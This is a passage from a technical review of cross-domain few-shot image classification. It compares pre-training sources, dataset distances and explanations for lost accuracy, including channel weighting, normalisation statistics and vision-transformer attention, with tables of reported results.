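| Places | 17.49 | 72.92 | 77.39 | 4.47 | 78.39 |
| CUB | 19.38 | 58.10 | 60.29 | 2.19 | 47.69 |
| Plantae | 20.29 | 53.26 | 70.56 | 17.30 | 59.77 |
| Cars | 20.34 | 44.39 | 66.40 | 22.01 | 45.60 |
| EuroSAT | 21.10 | 84.00 | 95.37 | 11.37 | 92.36 |
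| CropDiseases | 21.66 | 91.32 | 99.00 | 7.68 | 97.24 |
| ISIC | 22.20 | 40.84 | 56.94 | 16.10 | 46.76 |
| ChestX | 22.33 | 27.01 | 36.59 | 9.58 | 25.62 |

With all of ImageNet as the source, the order by distance is the same except that Cars and Plantae are swapped. The order of difficulty, from hardest to easiest, is quite different: ChestX, ISIC, CUB, Cars, Plantae, Places, EuroSAT, CropDiseases. EuroSAT (satellite images) and CropDiseases (diseased leaves) are the two easiest targets, even though both are farther from ImageNet than CUB (birds).

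The order also differs from the one in BSCD-FSL, where Guo and colleagues put CropDiseases closest to photographs. By EMD, EuroSAT is closer. Oh and colleagues conclude that perspective matters less than content and colour, the other two criteria behind the earlier order.

They recalculated the distances from ImageNet with eight other feature extractors. With all eight, EuroSAT stayed closer than CropDiseases, and CropDiseases fell behind ISIC. With two vision transformers, a different type of network from the ResNets, EuroSAT rose to second or third closest and CUB dropped to fifth. The same dataset can have a similarity of 0.95 with one extractor and 0.37 with another, so values from different extractors are not comparable. Only a coarse division holds with every extractor. Places, CUB, Cars, Plantae and EuroSAT are always the five closest datasets, and CropDiseases, ISIC and ChestX are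 always the three farthest.

Within those groups, the distances differ little. The distance from ImageNet is 21.88 to CropDiseases, 22.25 to ISIC and 22.28 to ChestX, which gives similarities of 0.803, 0.801 and 0.800. But accuracy on the three datasets differs by more than 60 points.

### When unlabelled target images beat labelled photographs

If distance is the problem, training on the target's own images should help even without labels. Oh and colleagues tested this with self-supervised learning, in which the network trains on a task made from the images themselves. For most targets they used SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping, recolouring and blurring it, and trains the network to give those two copies similar vectors and copies of different images dissimilar ones. The last column of the table shows the results. Both networks are evaluated on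 the same test, so the difficulty of the target cannot explain a difference between their results.

On EuroSAT, training on 5,400 unlabelled satellite images gave 92.36% accuracy, compared with 84.00% for training on 38,400 labelled photographs from miniImageNet. Unlabelled target images also gave a gain of about 6 points on both CropDiseases and ISIC. On CropDiseases, a ResNet-18 trained on the 1.28 million labelled images of ImageNet still scored only 92.81%, against 97.46% for SimCLR trained on unlabelled target images. In a further test with SimCLR, 5% of the target images (about 1,400 for EuroSAT) were enough to beat supervised training on ImageNet for every BSCD-FSL target except ChestX.

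On birds, by contrast, supervised training did better. SimCLR trained on CUB images scored 10 points below supervised training on miniImageNet, and with a ResNet-18 it scored 47.36%, against 83.93% for supervised training on ImageNet. On ChestX, the two kinds of training performed about equally well. SimCLR scored slightly below supervised training on miniImageNet, while BYOL, a self-supervised method that only pulls the two copies of an image together, scored slightly above it at 27.71%.

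Oh and colleagues measure the advantage of self-supervised training by the share of errors it removes. On CropDiseases the error fell from 8.68% to 2.76%, a reduction of 68%. The reduction was 52% on EuroSAT, 10% on ISIC and 1% on ChestX with BYOL. Among the four targets closer to photographs, it was 20% on Places, 14% on Plantae, 2% on Cars and −25% on CUB, where the error rose. The advantage shrinks as difficulty grows within each group of four, and it is larger in the distant group. Oh and colleagues suggest that on hard targets a network trained without labels has difficulty learning the features that separate the classes.

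This is a pattern across eight datasets, and it depends on choices that Oh and colleagues made after seeing results on the targets. They used BYOL for ChestX because it had done better there. MoCo, another self-supervised method, scored only 66.85% on EuroSAT when the images were altered less heavily, about 16 points below supervised training on miniImageNet. The unlabelled images also come from the test classes, which the strict version of the problem does not allow. STARTUP and related methods combine such images with labelled source data.

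### The same target with three kinds of pre-training

Oh and colleagues compare networks trained on different amounts of data, which makes the shortfall hard to interpret. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues ran a larger comparison in which only the pre-training changes. Their eight datasets are miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS (everyday photographs), Omniglot, three sets of historical writing (Greek letters, Egyptian hieroglyphs and Chinese characters), symbols from music notation, and medical images of organs. Each dataset served as a target and as a source for the others. They tested Matching, Prototypical and Relation Networks and rescaled all images to 40 × 40 pixels. The tasks were 5-way and 20-way, with 1, 5 or 10 support images per class. Each experiment used 4,000 test episodes and five repetitions.

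For each target, they compared three starting points. With no pre-training, a new network trains only on the support set. With in-domain pre-training, it first trains on other classes of the target dataset, as in the standard miniImageNet protocol. With out-of-domain pre-training, it first trains on one of the other datasets, and the results are averaged over these datasets.

Compared with no pre-training, in-domain pre-training raised accuracy by 33.41 points on average and out-of-domain pre-training by 23.75 points. Changing domains therefore lowered accuracy by an average of 9.66 points, which Galan-Cuenca and colleagues interpret as the amount by which the usual benchmarks overstate the accuracy of few-shot learners. Out-of-domain pre-training still gave more than two thirds of the in-domain gain.

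The difference varied a lot between targets. It was 2.02 points on miniImageNet and 2.98 on CIFAR-FS, but it must average about 12 points on the other six targets if the overall figure is a plain average of all eight. In-domain pre-training gained roughly 37 to 46 points on the handwriting and music datasets, but only 9.97 on miniImageNet and 13.43 on CIFAR-FS.

The choice of source mattered as much as whether the domain changed. On Omniglot with 5-way 1-shot tasks, in-domain pre-training on other Omniglot characters reached 62.3% accuracy, compared with an average of 43.4% for seven other sources. With 20-way 5-shot tasks, in-domain pre-training reached 61.7% and the other sources ranged from 45.5% to 72.6%, so the best of them beat in-domain pre-training by about 11 points.

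Transfer was less reliable in tasks with more classes. Out-of-domain pre-training raised accuracy by an average of 23.64 points in 5-way tasks and 10 points in 20-way tasks, where the gain was negative for the two sets of photographs. These averages do not combine to give 23.75, and the average gain for the same supervised pre-training over all pairs of source and target is 20.35 points in an appendix. The headline difference of 9.66 therefore changes by a few points depending on how the experiments are weighted.

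Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also trained the pre-trained learners further on small episodes drawn from the support set. This adaptation added 7.69 points of accuracy on average after out-of-domain pre-training, but only 1.37 after in-domain pre-training. The out-of-domain gain rose from 3.80 points with one image per class to 10.15 with ten. After in-domain pre-training, adapting to a single image per class lowered accuracy by 0.45 points. By simple addition, adaptation seems to cut the average loss from about 10 points to about 3, but this estimate is rough because the weighting is uneven.

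Source labels mattered little. One label-free method treated each source image as its own class, with altered copies as the support set and the original as the query. After adaptation, it gained 27.71 points over no pre-training, compared with 27.97 for pre-training with labels. Another method, which grouped the source images into 1,000 clusters and used the clusters as classes, gained 24.98 points. The sources also ranked in much the same order under the altered-copies method as under pre-training with labels. These results suggest that a source's value depends mostly on its images and less on how people have categorized them.

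The small loss that Galan-Cuenca and colleagues found on miniImageNet should be treated with caution. Devos and Grossglauser found a loss of 20 points there for Prototypical Networks trained on birds, with a ResNet-10 and 5-way 5-shot tasks. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues used small networks, shrank the miniImageNet photographs from 84 × 84 to 40 × 40 pixels and pre-trained for 4,000 episodes, a tenth of what Chen and colleagues used for 5-shot tasks. In-domain training on miniImageNet then gained only about 10 points, so little could be lost by changing the domain. Their average also includes CIFAR-FS, another set of everyday photographs, as a source. The sizes of the losses probably do not carry over to larger networks, but the finding that they differ widely between targets is more reliable because every target went through the same procedure.

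### Choosing a source before training

After adaptation, the best source beat the worst by 11.2 points on average and by 20.7 in the most sensitive case, so a way to predict the best source without training on all of them would be useful. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues calculated descriptors for each pair of source and target. Some compare simple properties, such as brightness or the number of images per class. Others measure how much the two datasets overlap in a feature space, how tightly the source classes cluster for a network trained on the target's support set, or how well a network trained to reconstruct the support images reconstructs source images.

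No single descriptor predicted the gain in accuracy well. The strongest correlation with the gain was 0.37, for images per class, and a yes-or-no variable for whether source and target belong to the same broad category, such as handwritten characters or medical images, correlated at 0.36. Factor analysis, a statistical method that condenses many correlated variables into a few combined ones, produced seven factors, the best of which correlated with the gain at 0.75. In the median case, choosing the source with the highest value of this factor gave an accuracy within 1.37 points of the best source.

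The result is weaker than it looks because Galan-Cuenca and colleagues chose and scored the factor on the same pairs of datasets. They picked the factor that correlated best with the observed gains, and one of the rotations they tried in the factor analysis was aligned with those gains. The eight datasets also give only 56 ordered pairs. Picking a source by the yes-or-no category alone did nearly as well, with a median gap of 2.41 points. Picking by how fully the source covers the target in the feature space of DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, gave the same median gap. Both varied more from target to target than the combined factor did.

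Other researchers have tried to predict which pre-trained model will do best on a target, usually with scores calculated from the model's features for labelled target images. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, tested seven such scores on eight medical datasets, using models trained on ImageNet or on other medical images. The scores agreed poorly with the models' actual ranking after fine-tuning, and they could change sharply with the sample of target images. For breast ultrasound, Claßen and colleagues drew five random samples of 5% of the training images, about 27 each. One score, LogME, ranked the model trained on blood cells first for four samples and last for the fifth.

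The true ranking was also unstable. The same blood-cell model came third, sixth or tenth after fine-tuning, depending on which target images the researchers used. With so few labelled images, there may be no consistently best source to predict.

Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, found a different flaw in the usual test of such scores. They ranked the candidate models once, mostly by size, and used that ranking for every target. Its agreement with the true rankings was 0.91, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.57 for the best published score. Their candidates differed in architecture rather than training data, but the same problem applies to choosing sources. If one source is good for most targets, a method that has only found that source can seem to match sources to targets. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues compare their choice with the best, worst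 and average source, but not with a single source used for every target. *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) adds that such scores predict much worse for models pre-trained on datasets other than ImageNet.

### Whether accuracy falls smoothly with distance

By the measures available, a learner's accuracy on a new kind of image depends mainly on how hard that dataset is, and much less on its distance from the training data. Across the eight targets in the table, the accuracy of the network trained on miniImageNet has a correlation of 0.95 with the accuracy of the network trained on the target itself, but only −0.30 with EMD. Eight datasets are few, but the difference between the correlations is large.

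The shortfall is a better test because it accounts for the difficulty of the target task. Its correlation with distance is positive but weak, at 0.37. The largest shortfalls are on Cars and Plantae, which are in the middle of the distance scale. ChestX, the farthest target, has a smaller shortfall than EuroSAT. The shortfall for CUB is probably too low, since the network trained on 12 images per species was a poor reference.

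Sources at about the same distance from a target can also lead to very different accuracy. Cars lies 20.13 from ImageNet and 20.23 from tieredImageNet, a subset with 351 training classes. A ResNet-18 scores 66.38% on Cars when trained on ImageNet and 45.18% when trained on tieredImageNet. ImageNet has about ten classes of cars, which hardly affect an average over a thousand classes. It is also almost three times as large as tieredImageNet, and the distance formula doesn't account for size.

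A source domain that looks closer to the target can even lead to lower accuracy. Claßen and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 4,708 labelled chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. The network pre-trained on 78,468 other chest X-rays reached an accuracy of 88.8%, and the one pre-trained on ImageNet reached 95.7%. However, a few-shot learner has far fewer labelled images, and the ImageNet network was pre-trained on 16 times as many images as the X-ray network.

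## Why features and classifiers learned on one domain fail on another

A learner trained on photographs can fail on satellite images or skin lesions for two different reasons. Its feature extractor may discard details that the new task needs, or it may keep them while the classifier gives them too little weight. Experiments support both explanations, though the evidence for wrong weighting is more direct. Researchers have also blamed statistics that the network saves from its training images, meta-learners that specialise in their training tasks, and early layers that need to change. The evidence for these is mixed. For vision transformers, a newer type of network, the evidence for most of the explanations consists of effects smaller than one percentage point.

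### A bound from domain adaptation

Domain adaptation, in which source and target share their labels, has a theorem that limits how large a classifier's error on the target can be. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues use a version of it written for few-shot episodes:

$$R_{tgt}(\theta)\;\lesssim\;R_{src}(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal H}\big(f_\theta\#P_{src}(X),\,f_\theta\#P_{tgt}(X)\big)+\lambda.$$

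The target risk $R_{tgt}$ is the expected loss on the query images of a random target episode after the learner has used the support set. The source risk $R_{src}$ is the same quantity for source episodes.

The discrepancy, disc, measures how well the best classifier from a chosen family $\mathcal H$ can separate the extractor's feature vectors for source images from those for target images.

The joint error λ is the combined error, across both domains, of the best single predictor. If the extractor gives melanomas and ordinary moles the same vectors, no predictor built on those vectors can separate them, so λ stays high even if the learner classifies photographs accurately.

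Lowering one term can raise another. For example, an extractor that gave every image the same vector would have zero discrepancy between domains, but the learner could only guess.

For ordinary domain adaptation the proof is short. Let *h* be the trained classifier and *h\** the classifier with the lowest combined error on the two domains. Write $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ for error rates on source and target, and $\varepsilon(h,h^*)$ for the share of images on which the two classifiers disagree. Then

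$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)+\tfrac12 d\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d+\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*).$$

When *h* is wrong on an image, either *h\** is wrong too or the two disagree, which gives the first inequality. The discrepancy *d* is defined so that the rate of disagreement differs between the domains by at most half of *d*. The last inequality follows from the same argument applied to the source, and the errors of *h\** on the two domains add up to λ.

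The argument depends on a single *h\** that can label images from both domains. No such classifier exists when the base classes are robins and yawls and the novel classes are melanomas and moles. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues substitute a predictor that builds a classifier from each support set, but that classifier changes with each episode, while the proof compares fixed classifiers. They acknowledge that the classical bounds do not directly cover episodes with disjoint classes, and they write ≲ where the theorem has ≤. The relation therefore helps identify possible sources of lost accuracy but does not predict accuracy, and estimating λ would take many labelled target images, which a few-shot learner lacks.

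### Details that training on base classes removes

Training on base classes rewards a network for placing images of one class close together and away from other classes, but not for preserving differences within a class. ImageNet puts all commercial airliners in a single class, so a network can discard the differences between types of airliner without increasing its training loss, and then has trouble when a test requires telling the types apart. *CrossTransformers* (Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman, 2020) calls this supervision collapse. It raises the joint error in the bound, because no classifier can recover information that the features no longer contain.

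To make the collapse visible, researchers trained Prototypical Networks on 712 ImageNet classes. For each of a set of images from other ImageNet classes, they then found the nine images with the nearest feature vectors, searching both the training classes and the new ones. Only 5% of these neighbours belonged to the same class as the query image. The neighbours of a knot included several gila monsters, and one screw was matched with buckeyes, some photographed singly and some in a pile. Often many of the neighbours came from one wrong training class even though they looked quite different from one another, as one would expect if the features mostly encode which training class an image resembles. However, the training classes far outnumber the new ones, so any imperfect network would return many wrong neighbours.

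Accuracy also drops on new ImageNet classes. Prototypical Networks score around 50% on classes held out for validation, in tasks where guessing gives about 5%, while an equivalent classifier trained on those classes scores about 84%. Both are tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the collapse does not require a change of domain. Part of the 34-point gap is the usual advantage of having trained on the classes being tested, and Doersch and colleagues hypothesize that the collapse explains the rest.

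One experiment changed the training task so that the network had to keep the differences between images of the same class. In half of the training episodes, each image was its own class, and the query images were altered copies (cropped or recoloured, for example) of the support images. With a ResNet-34, accuracy rose from 49.87% to 68.50% on Omniglot's handwritten characters and from 54.40% to 58.11% on traffic signs. In a control, the training images were altered in the same way but kept their ordinary class labels, and accuracy fell on nine of the ten test datasets, so the gains come from the new task and not from the altered images.

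The gains fit the hypothesis only partly. Accuracy rose 1.6 points on Aircraft, the clearest case of many test classes falling inside one training class. It rose 18.6 points on Omniglot, although ImageNet has no handwriting classes whose internal differences the network could have discarded. It fell by about a point on fungi and flowers. Some of the benefit may come from learning more varied features. The collapse would still explain why Baseline++, with its tightly clustered classes, did worse than the Baseline on birds, as Chen and colleagues suspected.

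### Channels with the wrong weight

Each number in a feature vector is a channel, and different channels respond to different visual patterns. Channels with larger values have more influence on distances between vectors, so the sizes of the values act as weights that reflect what mattered for the base classes.

Suppose the feature vectors have two channels, the first responding strongly to leaf shape and the second weakly to leaf spots. Two leaf diseases, A and B, have the prototypes (8, 1) and (10, 3), and a query image of a leaf with disease B has the vector (8, 2.8). Its squared distance is 0² + 1.8² = 3.24 from A and 2² + 0.2² = 4.04 from B, so the learner assigns it to A, even though its second channel is closer to B's. If the first channel is halved for every image, the prototypes become (4, 1) and (5, 3) and the query becomes (4, 2.8). The squared distance from A is still 3.24, but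 the squared distance from B falls to 1.04, so the learner correctly assigns the query to B.

Luo, Xu and Xu (2022), in *Channel Importance Matters in Few-Shot Image Classification*, worked out what the weights should be. For two classes, and assuming that the channels are uncorrelated, they derived an upper limit on the error of the nearest-prototype rule and chose the weights that make it smallest. The best size for channel *l* is proportional to

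$$\frac{|a_l-b_l|}{v_l+w_l},$$

where $a_l$ and $b_l$ are the channel's means in the two classes and $v_l$ and $w_l$ its variances within them. A channel deserves weight if the classes differ on it by a lot compared with how much images of the same class differ. They show this for apple leaves with two diseases, scab and black rot, using a network trained on miniImageNet. On one of its 640 channels, the class means were 0.03 apart and the variances 0.13 and 0.11. On another, the means were 0.13 apart and the variances 0.03 and 0.08, so the formula gives that channel several times the weight. They picked these two channels to illustrate the problem, and most are less extreme.

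The main experiment applies the ideal weights to Prototypical Networks trained on miniImageNet and leaves the feature extractor unchanged. Each task has two classes with five support images each, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent on seven of the ten test datasets and the average of all ten.

| Test dataset | Original weights | Ideal weights | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
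| miniImageNet, novel classes | 90.5 | 93.1 | 2.6 |
| Fungi | 74.6 | 88.4 | 13.8 |
| Sketches | 71.9 | 81.2 | 9.3 |
| CUB (birds) | 80.6 | 88.7 | 8.1 |
| CropDiseases | 89.2 | 95.6 | 6.4 |
| EuroSAT | 86.5 | 91.5 | 5.0 |
| ISIC | 65.7 | 69.1 | 3.4 |
| Average of ten | 80.7 | 87.7 | 7.0 |

Luo and colleagues calculate the ideal weights from labelled images of the whole target dataset, which no few-shot learner has. This extra knowledge should raise accuracy somewhat even without a change of domain, and the 2.6-point gain on miniImageNet gives an idea of how much. The gains on fungi, sketches and birds are three to five times as large, so the existing features can support much higher accuracy on these targets than the usual classifier achieves. On ISIC, the ideal weights raise accuracy little, so the low accuracy on skin lesions must come mostly from missing features or the difficulty of the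 task.

Networks also adjust their channels too little on their own when the images change. Luo and colleagues compared average channel sizes across datasets, on a scale where 0 means identical. The sizes for satellite images differed by 1.30 from those for the training images, but by 5.62 from the ideal. For miniImageNet's novel classes, the two figures were 0.18 and 0.72. To reach the ideal, many small channels had to grow at least tenfold, and large ones had to shrink to a fifth of their size or less.

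A correction that uses no target labels supports the diagnosis. It replaces each channel value λ (unrelated to the λ of the bound) with $1/\ln^{1.3}(1/\lambda+1)$, which brings large and small values closer together. For example, 0.1 and 0.01 become 0.32 and 0.14, so their ratio falls from 10 to 2.3. Averaged over 11 trained networks, the correction raised 5-way 5-shot accuracy on all 19 test datasets, with gains ranging from 0.5 points on ChestX to 7.5 on Omniglot. When Luo and colleagues trained a network on each of ten datasets and tested each network on all ten, the correction helped only where training and test data differed. This is good evidence that the change of task causes the wrong weights.

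Fine-tuning the whole feature extractor removes most of the problem, since the correction no longer helped afterwards. The correction helped a linear classifier less as the number of labels grew, but it kept helping the nearest-prototype rule up to 400 labelled images per class. That rule cannot reweight the channels, however many labels it gets. This may be one reason Prototypical Networks improved so little on BSCD-FSL between 20 and 50 images per class, although Luo and colleagues ran the comparison only on miniImageNet's own novel classes.

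### Normalisation statistics and image style

Many image networks, including the ResNets in most of these experiments, contain batch normalisation layers. During training, these layers subtract each channel's mean over the current batch of images and divide by its standard deviation. At test time, they usually use averages of these values saved from training.

Those averages can be wrong for a new domain. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on photographs, but a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on X-rays. Normalizing the X-ray values with the saved statistics gives a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, instead of 0 and 1. The next layer then receives values that were rare in training and vary half as much as the training values did.

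Doersch and colleagues compared the saved statistics with statistics calculated from the support set at test time. For Prototypical Networks with a ResNet-34, the support-set statistics raised accuracy from 47.45% to 54.40% on traffic signs and from 51.63% to 56.47% on aircraft. But accuracy fell from 57.22% to 49.87% on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, and by nearly 4 points on COCO, a set of everyday objects in cluttered scenes. If wrong statistics were the main problem, Omniglot should have been among the datasets that benefited most.

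The result also depends on how the network was trained. For networks trained to tell single images apart, support-set statistics gave higher accuracy than saved statistics on eight of the ten datasets, with a gain of 13 points on birds. Doersch and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned to use batch normalisation to pass information between the images in an episode, such as the type of episode, and that the saved statistics block this. If so, some of the 13-point gain is unrelated to the change of domain.

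On BSCD-FSL, Guo and colleagues tried fine-tuning with normalisation statistics from the query images. Average accuracy was 68.14%, only 0.9 points above ordinary fine-tuning of all layers, and the method needs all the query images at once. Wrong statistics are thus a real fault with a clear mechanism, but how much they reduce accuracy varies from a lot to not at all.

The idea of image style generalises this from batches to single images. Li and colleagues define the style of an image as the mean and standard deviation of each channel over all positions in a feature map of height *H* and width *W*:

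$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}F_{c,h,w},\qquad \sigma_c=\sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}(F_{c,h,w}-\mu_c)^2+\epsilon}.$$

Here $F_{c,h,w}$ is the value of channel *c* at one position, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In this view, lighting, contrast and texture mostly shift and scale whole channels, and the image's content is the pattern that remains once the shift and scaling are removed. A network that relies on the style of its source images will then do badly on images with a different style.

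Style can be separated from content only in the earlier part of a network. In the last layer of a ResNet, the means of the channels over all positions form the feature vector, so removing them would remove everything the classifier uses. Li and colleagues alter style only in the first three of the network's four blocks, arguing that shallow blocks produce more transferable features.

The evidence that style causes the drop in accuracy is mostly indirect. Methods that vary the style of source images during training often score higher on new domains, but variation of any kind can make a network more robust. One such method, feature-wise transformation, randomly scales and shifts channels during training, and it did not help on BSCD-FSL.

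### Specialisation in the source tasks

Guo and colleagues offer another explanation for meta-learning's poor results. Meta-learning relies on the implicit assumption that test tasks come from the same distribution as the source tasks. The models may therefore fit the source tasks so closely that they generalise worse to others.

This specialisation could affect either the features or the rule that compares them. The Relation Network's trained relation module is the most obvious candidate for a specialised rule. In the comparison by Galan-Cuenca and colleagues, Prototypical Networks gained the most from pre-training on another domain, over 30 points on several datasets, while Matching and Relation Networks gained less. The researchers suggest that comparison with a class mean transfers better than a flexible, trained similarity function, which may need more data from the target domain.

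Matching Networks do not fit this explanation. Their basic form has no trained comparison module, yet they gained about as little as Relation Networks. They also lost more accuracy than Relation or Prototypical Networks on the bird test. So there is little evidence that a trained comparison rule is the main problem.

The case for specialised features is stronger. Luo and colleagues trained the same ResNet-12 on miniImageNet in two ways, with the episodes of Prototypical Networks and with ordinary classification of all the base classes. They classified test images by the nearest class mean in both cases, so the difference in accuracy must come mostly from the features. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracy in percent. The last column shows the lead of ordinary training after the channel correction is applied to both networks.

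| Test dataset | Episodic training | Ordinary training | Lead of ordinary training (points) | Lead after channel correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, novel classes | 73.5 | 75.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| CUB | 57.0 | 59.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| CropDiseases | 73.3 | 80.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| EuroSAT | 67.3 | 75.7 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Omniglot | 77.6 | 86.9 | 9.3 | 5.2 |
| ISIC | 36.8 | 40.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| ChestX | 23.0 | 24.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

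Ordinary training beats meta-learning by about 2.5 points on miniImageNet and birds, and by 7 to 9 points on crops, satellite images and handwriting. The channel correction removes a quarter to a half of this lead on most of the datasets. Meta-learning therefore seems to do worse partly because its channel weights are more wrong than those from ordinary training.

The kind of task can also matter when the images stay the same. Doersch and colleagues observed that Prototypical Networks trained only on ImageNet episodes with closely related classes had trouble with the broader distinctions that COCO requires, so they drew the classes for half of the episodes at random. This observation supports the explanation that Guo and colleagues offered only as a possibility.

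### Whether early layers have to change

The first layers of an image network respond to edges, colours and simple textures. Researchers generally expect these to be useful for any image, so the usual advice is to keep them and retrain the later layers. Guo and colleagues checked which layers actually change when a ResNet-10 trained on miniImageNet is fine-tuned on the BSCD-FSL targets. For each layer, they calculated the relative change

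$$\frac{|\theta-\hat\theta|}{|\theta|},$$

where θ stands for the weights before fine-tuning and $\hat\theta$ for the weights after, and averaged it over the layer's weights and 100 runs. The first layer changed the most on all four targets and with every number of support images. They conclude that lower layers still need adjustment when the target domain differs from the source.

Their accuracy figures do not support that conclusion. Average accuracy stayed between 67.17% and 67.41% whether they fine-tuned the last layer of the extractor, the last two, the last three or all of them, and the differences are smaller than the confidence intervals. With 50 images per class, tuning all layers was 1.4 points better than tuning only the last on skin lesions, but 1.5 points worse on X-rays. The first layer changes when it is fine-tuned, but accuracy does not depend on that change. A large relative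 change may also just mean that the weights started small.

However, *Revisiting Continuity of Image Tokens for Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2025) cites three studies that found low-level local features transfer more easily than high-level ones. The claim that early layers have to change is therefore a conjecture, at least for support sets of this size.

### Attention in vision transformers

Standard vision transformers have no batch normalisation, and the explanations proposed for their failures on new domains centre on attention. A transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each one into a vector called a token. In each layer, every token collects a weighted average of information from the others, with weights that depend on trained parts of the network called query and key projections. An extra token, the class token, starts with the same value for every image, and its final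 value usually serves as the feature vector.

In *Attention Temperature Matters in ViT-Based Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2024) took a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet without labels and trained it further on miniImageNet. The class token drew information mostly from the pictured object on miniImageNet, but on the BSCD-FSL targets it often put most of its weight on itself or spread it over irrelevant areas. The team then varied the attention step in the last block. The table gives 5-way 1-shot accuracy in percent and the average similarity between target and source features, measured by CKA, on which identical features score 1.

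| Attention in the last block | miniImageNet | Average of four targets | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 92.59 | 51.82 | 0.176 |
| Equal weight for every token | 89.53 | 52.50 | 0.201 |
| No mixing of tokens | 87.45 | 50.63 | 0.549 |
| Features before the attention step | 90.17 | 51.99 | 0.412 |

The trained attention weights add 2.4 points on miniImageNet. On the targets, equal weights do better by 0.7 points on average, though not on skin lesions. Zou, Ma and colleagues conclude that equal attention is better than wrong attention. Without mixing, similarity between the domains is by far the highest, but accuracy is the lowest on both. This illustrates the trade-off in the domain-adaptation bound, since bringing the domains closer together doesn't help if the features become less useful.

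In a companion study, *A Closer Look at the CLS Token for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Zou, Yi and colleagues replaced the class token's trained starting value with a random one at test time. Accuracy on miniImageNet fell, but the average over the four targets rose from 52.22% to 52.81%, almost entirely because of gains on crops and satellite images. Source and target features also became more similar. The researchers argue that the class token absorbs information about the source domain because all patches of all images share it. On miniImageNet, the token resembles the blurred parts of a picture, often the background, while on satellite images and X-rays it matches more or less random regions.

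Inserting the class token at a later block instead, and discarding its trained value, lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 3.7 points, so the effect is specific to the input layer. The gain also shrank to 0.2 points once a new classifier had been trained on the support set, and on skin lesions it became a loss of almost half a point. Later work still builds on the finding. For example, *CASP* (2026) adds a trained vector to the class token to cancel the source information in it.

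Yi, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Random Registers for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, added extra tokens to the input during source training. Trained tokens lowered accuracy on the target domains and moved the model's attention to the background, even in source images. Tokens of random noise, which were dropped at test time, raised accuracy. When the researchers disturbed the attention weights with noise, the loss increased most in the model with trained tokens and least in the one with random tokens.

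They interpret the random tokens as a form of sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method for finding weights at which the loss stays low under the worst small disturbance. The analogy is loose, because random tokens produce an arbitrary disturbance rather than the worst one. The experiments show that noise during training helps and that extra trained tokens hurt, but they don't show that sharpness is the reason.

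These three studies share authors and test on the same four targets, and the first two report gains of well under one point. The observation that attention becomes less focused on new domains extends beyond these studies. *Remedying Target-Domain Astigmatism for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) finds it in models that locate objects, where scattered attention occurs alongside boxes that are too large. It remains unclear whether scattered attention causes the loss of accuracy or is a symptom of features that do not suit the images. *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge* lists five recent explanations of the problem in CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. One of them, from *Addressing Exacerbated Attention Sink for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026), attributes misplaced attention mainly to few-shot fine-tuning and less to the change of domain.

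## Reducing the loss when only one training domain is available

When only one source domain is available, researchers can recover some of the accuracy a model loses on a distant target by changing how it trains on the source, retraining it on unlabelled target images, or adapting it to each task's support set. Adapting to the support set has brought the largest gains. However, some of the best scores depend on learning rates that researchers tuned with labelled images from the target datasets, and a few-shot learner has no labelled target images beyond its support set.

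### Random scaling and shifting of feature channels

New kinds of image shift and rescale the channels of a network's feature maps. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification via Learned Feature-Wise Transformation*, imitated this during training, so that the part of the learner that compares images would meet a wider range of features. Their feature-wise transformation layer multiplies each channel by one random number and adds another:

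$$\hat z_{c,h,w}=\gamma_c\,z_{c,h,w}+\beta_c,\qquad \gamma_c\sim N(1,\mathrm{softplus}(\theta_\gamma)),\quad \beta_c\sim N(0,\mathrm{softplus}(\theta_\beta)).$$

Here $z_{c,h,w}$ is the value of channel *c* at one position, *N*(*m*, *s*) is a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and softplus(θ) = ln(1 + e^θ) keeps the standard deviation positive. If γ is 1.5 and β is −0.4, the values 2 and 3 become 2.6 and 4.1. All positions in a channel share γ and β, so the layer changes each channel's mean and standard deviation (the style of the image) but keeps the pattern within the channel.

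Tseng and colleagues put one such layer after the last batch normalisation of every block of a ResNet-10 and removed the layers after training. They set θ_γ to 0.3 and θ_β to 0.5 by hand, which gives standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.97 under the formula. The disturbance is strong enough that about one random scale in eight is negative and flips the sign of its channel.

They pre-trained the network on miniImageNet, then meta-trained it with and without the layers. The table shows the change in 5-way 5-shot accuracy, in percentage points, for three learners, the last of which compares images with a graph neural network.

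| Learner | miniImageNet, novel classes | CUB | Cars | Places | Plantae |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Networks | +1.57 | +3.86 | +2.25 | +1.39 | −4.84 |
| Relation Network | +2.78 | +1.69 | +2.58 | +2.96 | +1.08 |
| Graph neural network | +1.11 | +4.73 | +0.62 | +3.10 | +1.32 |

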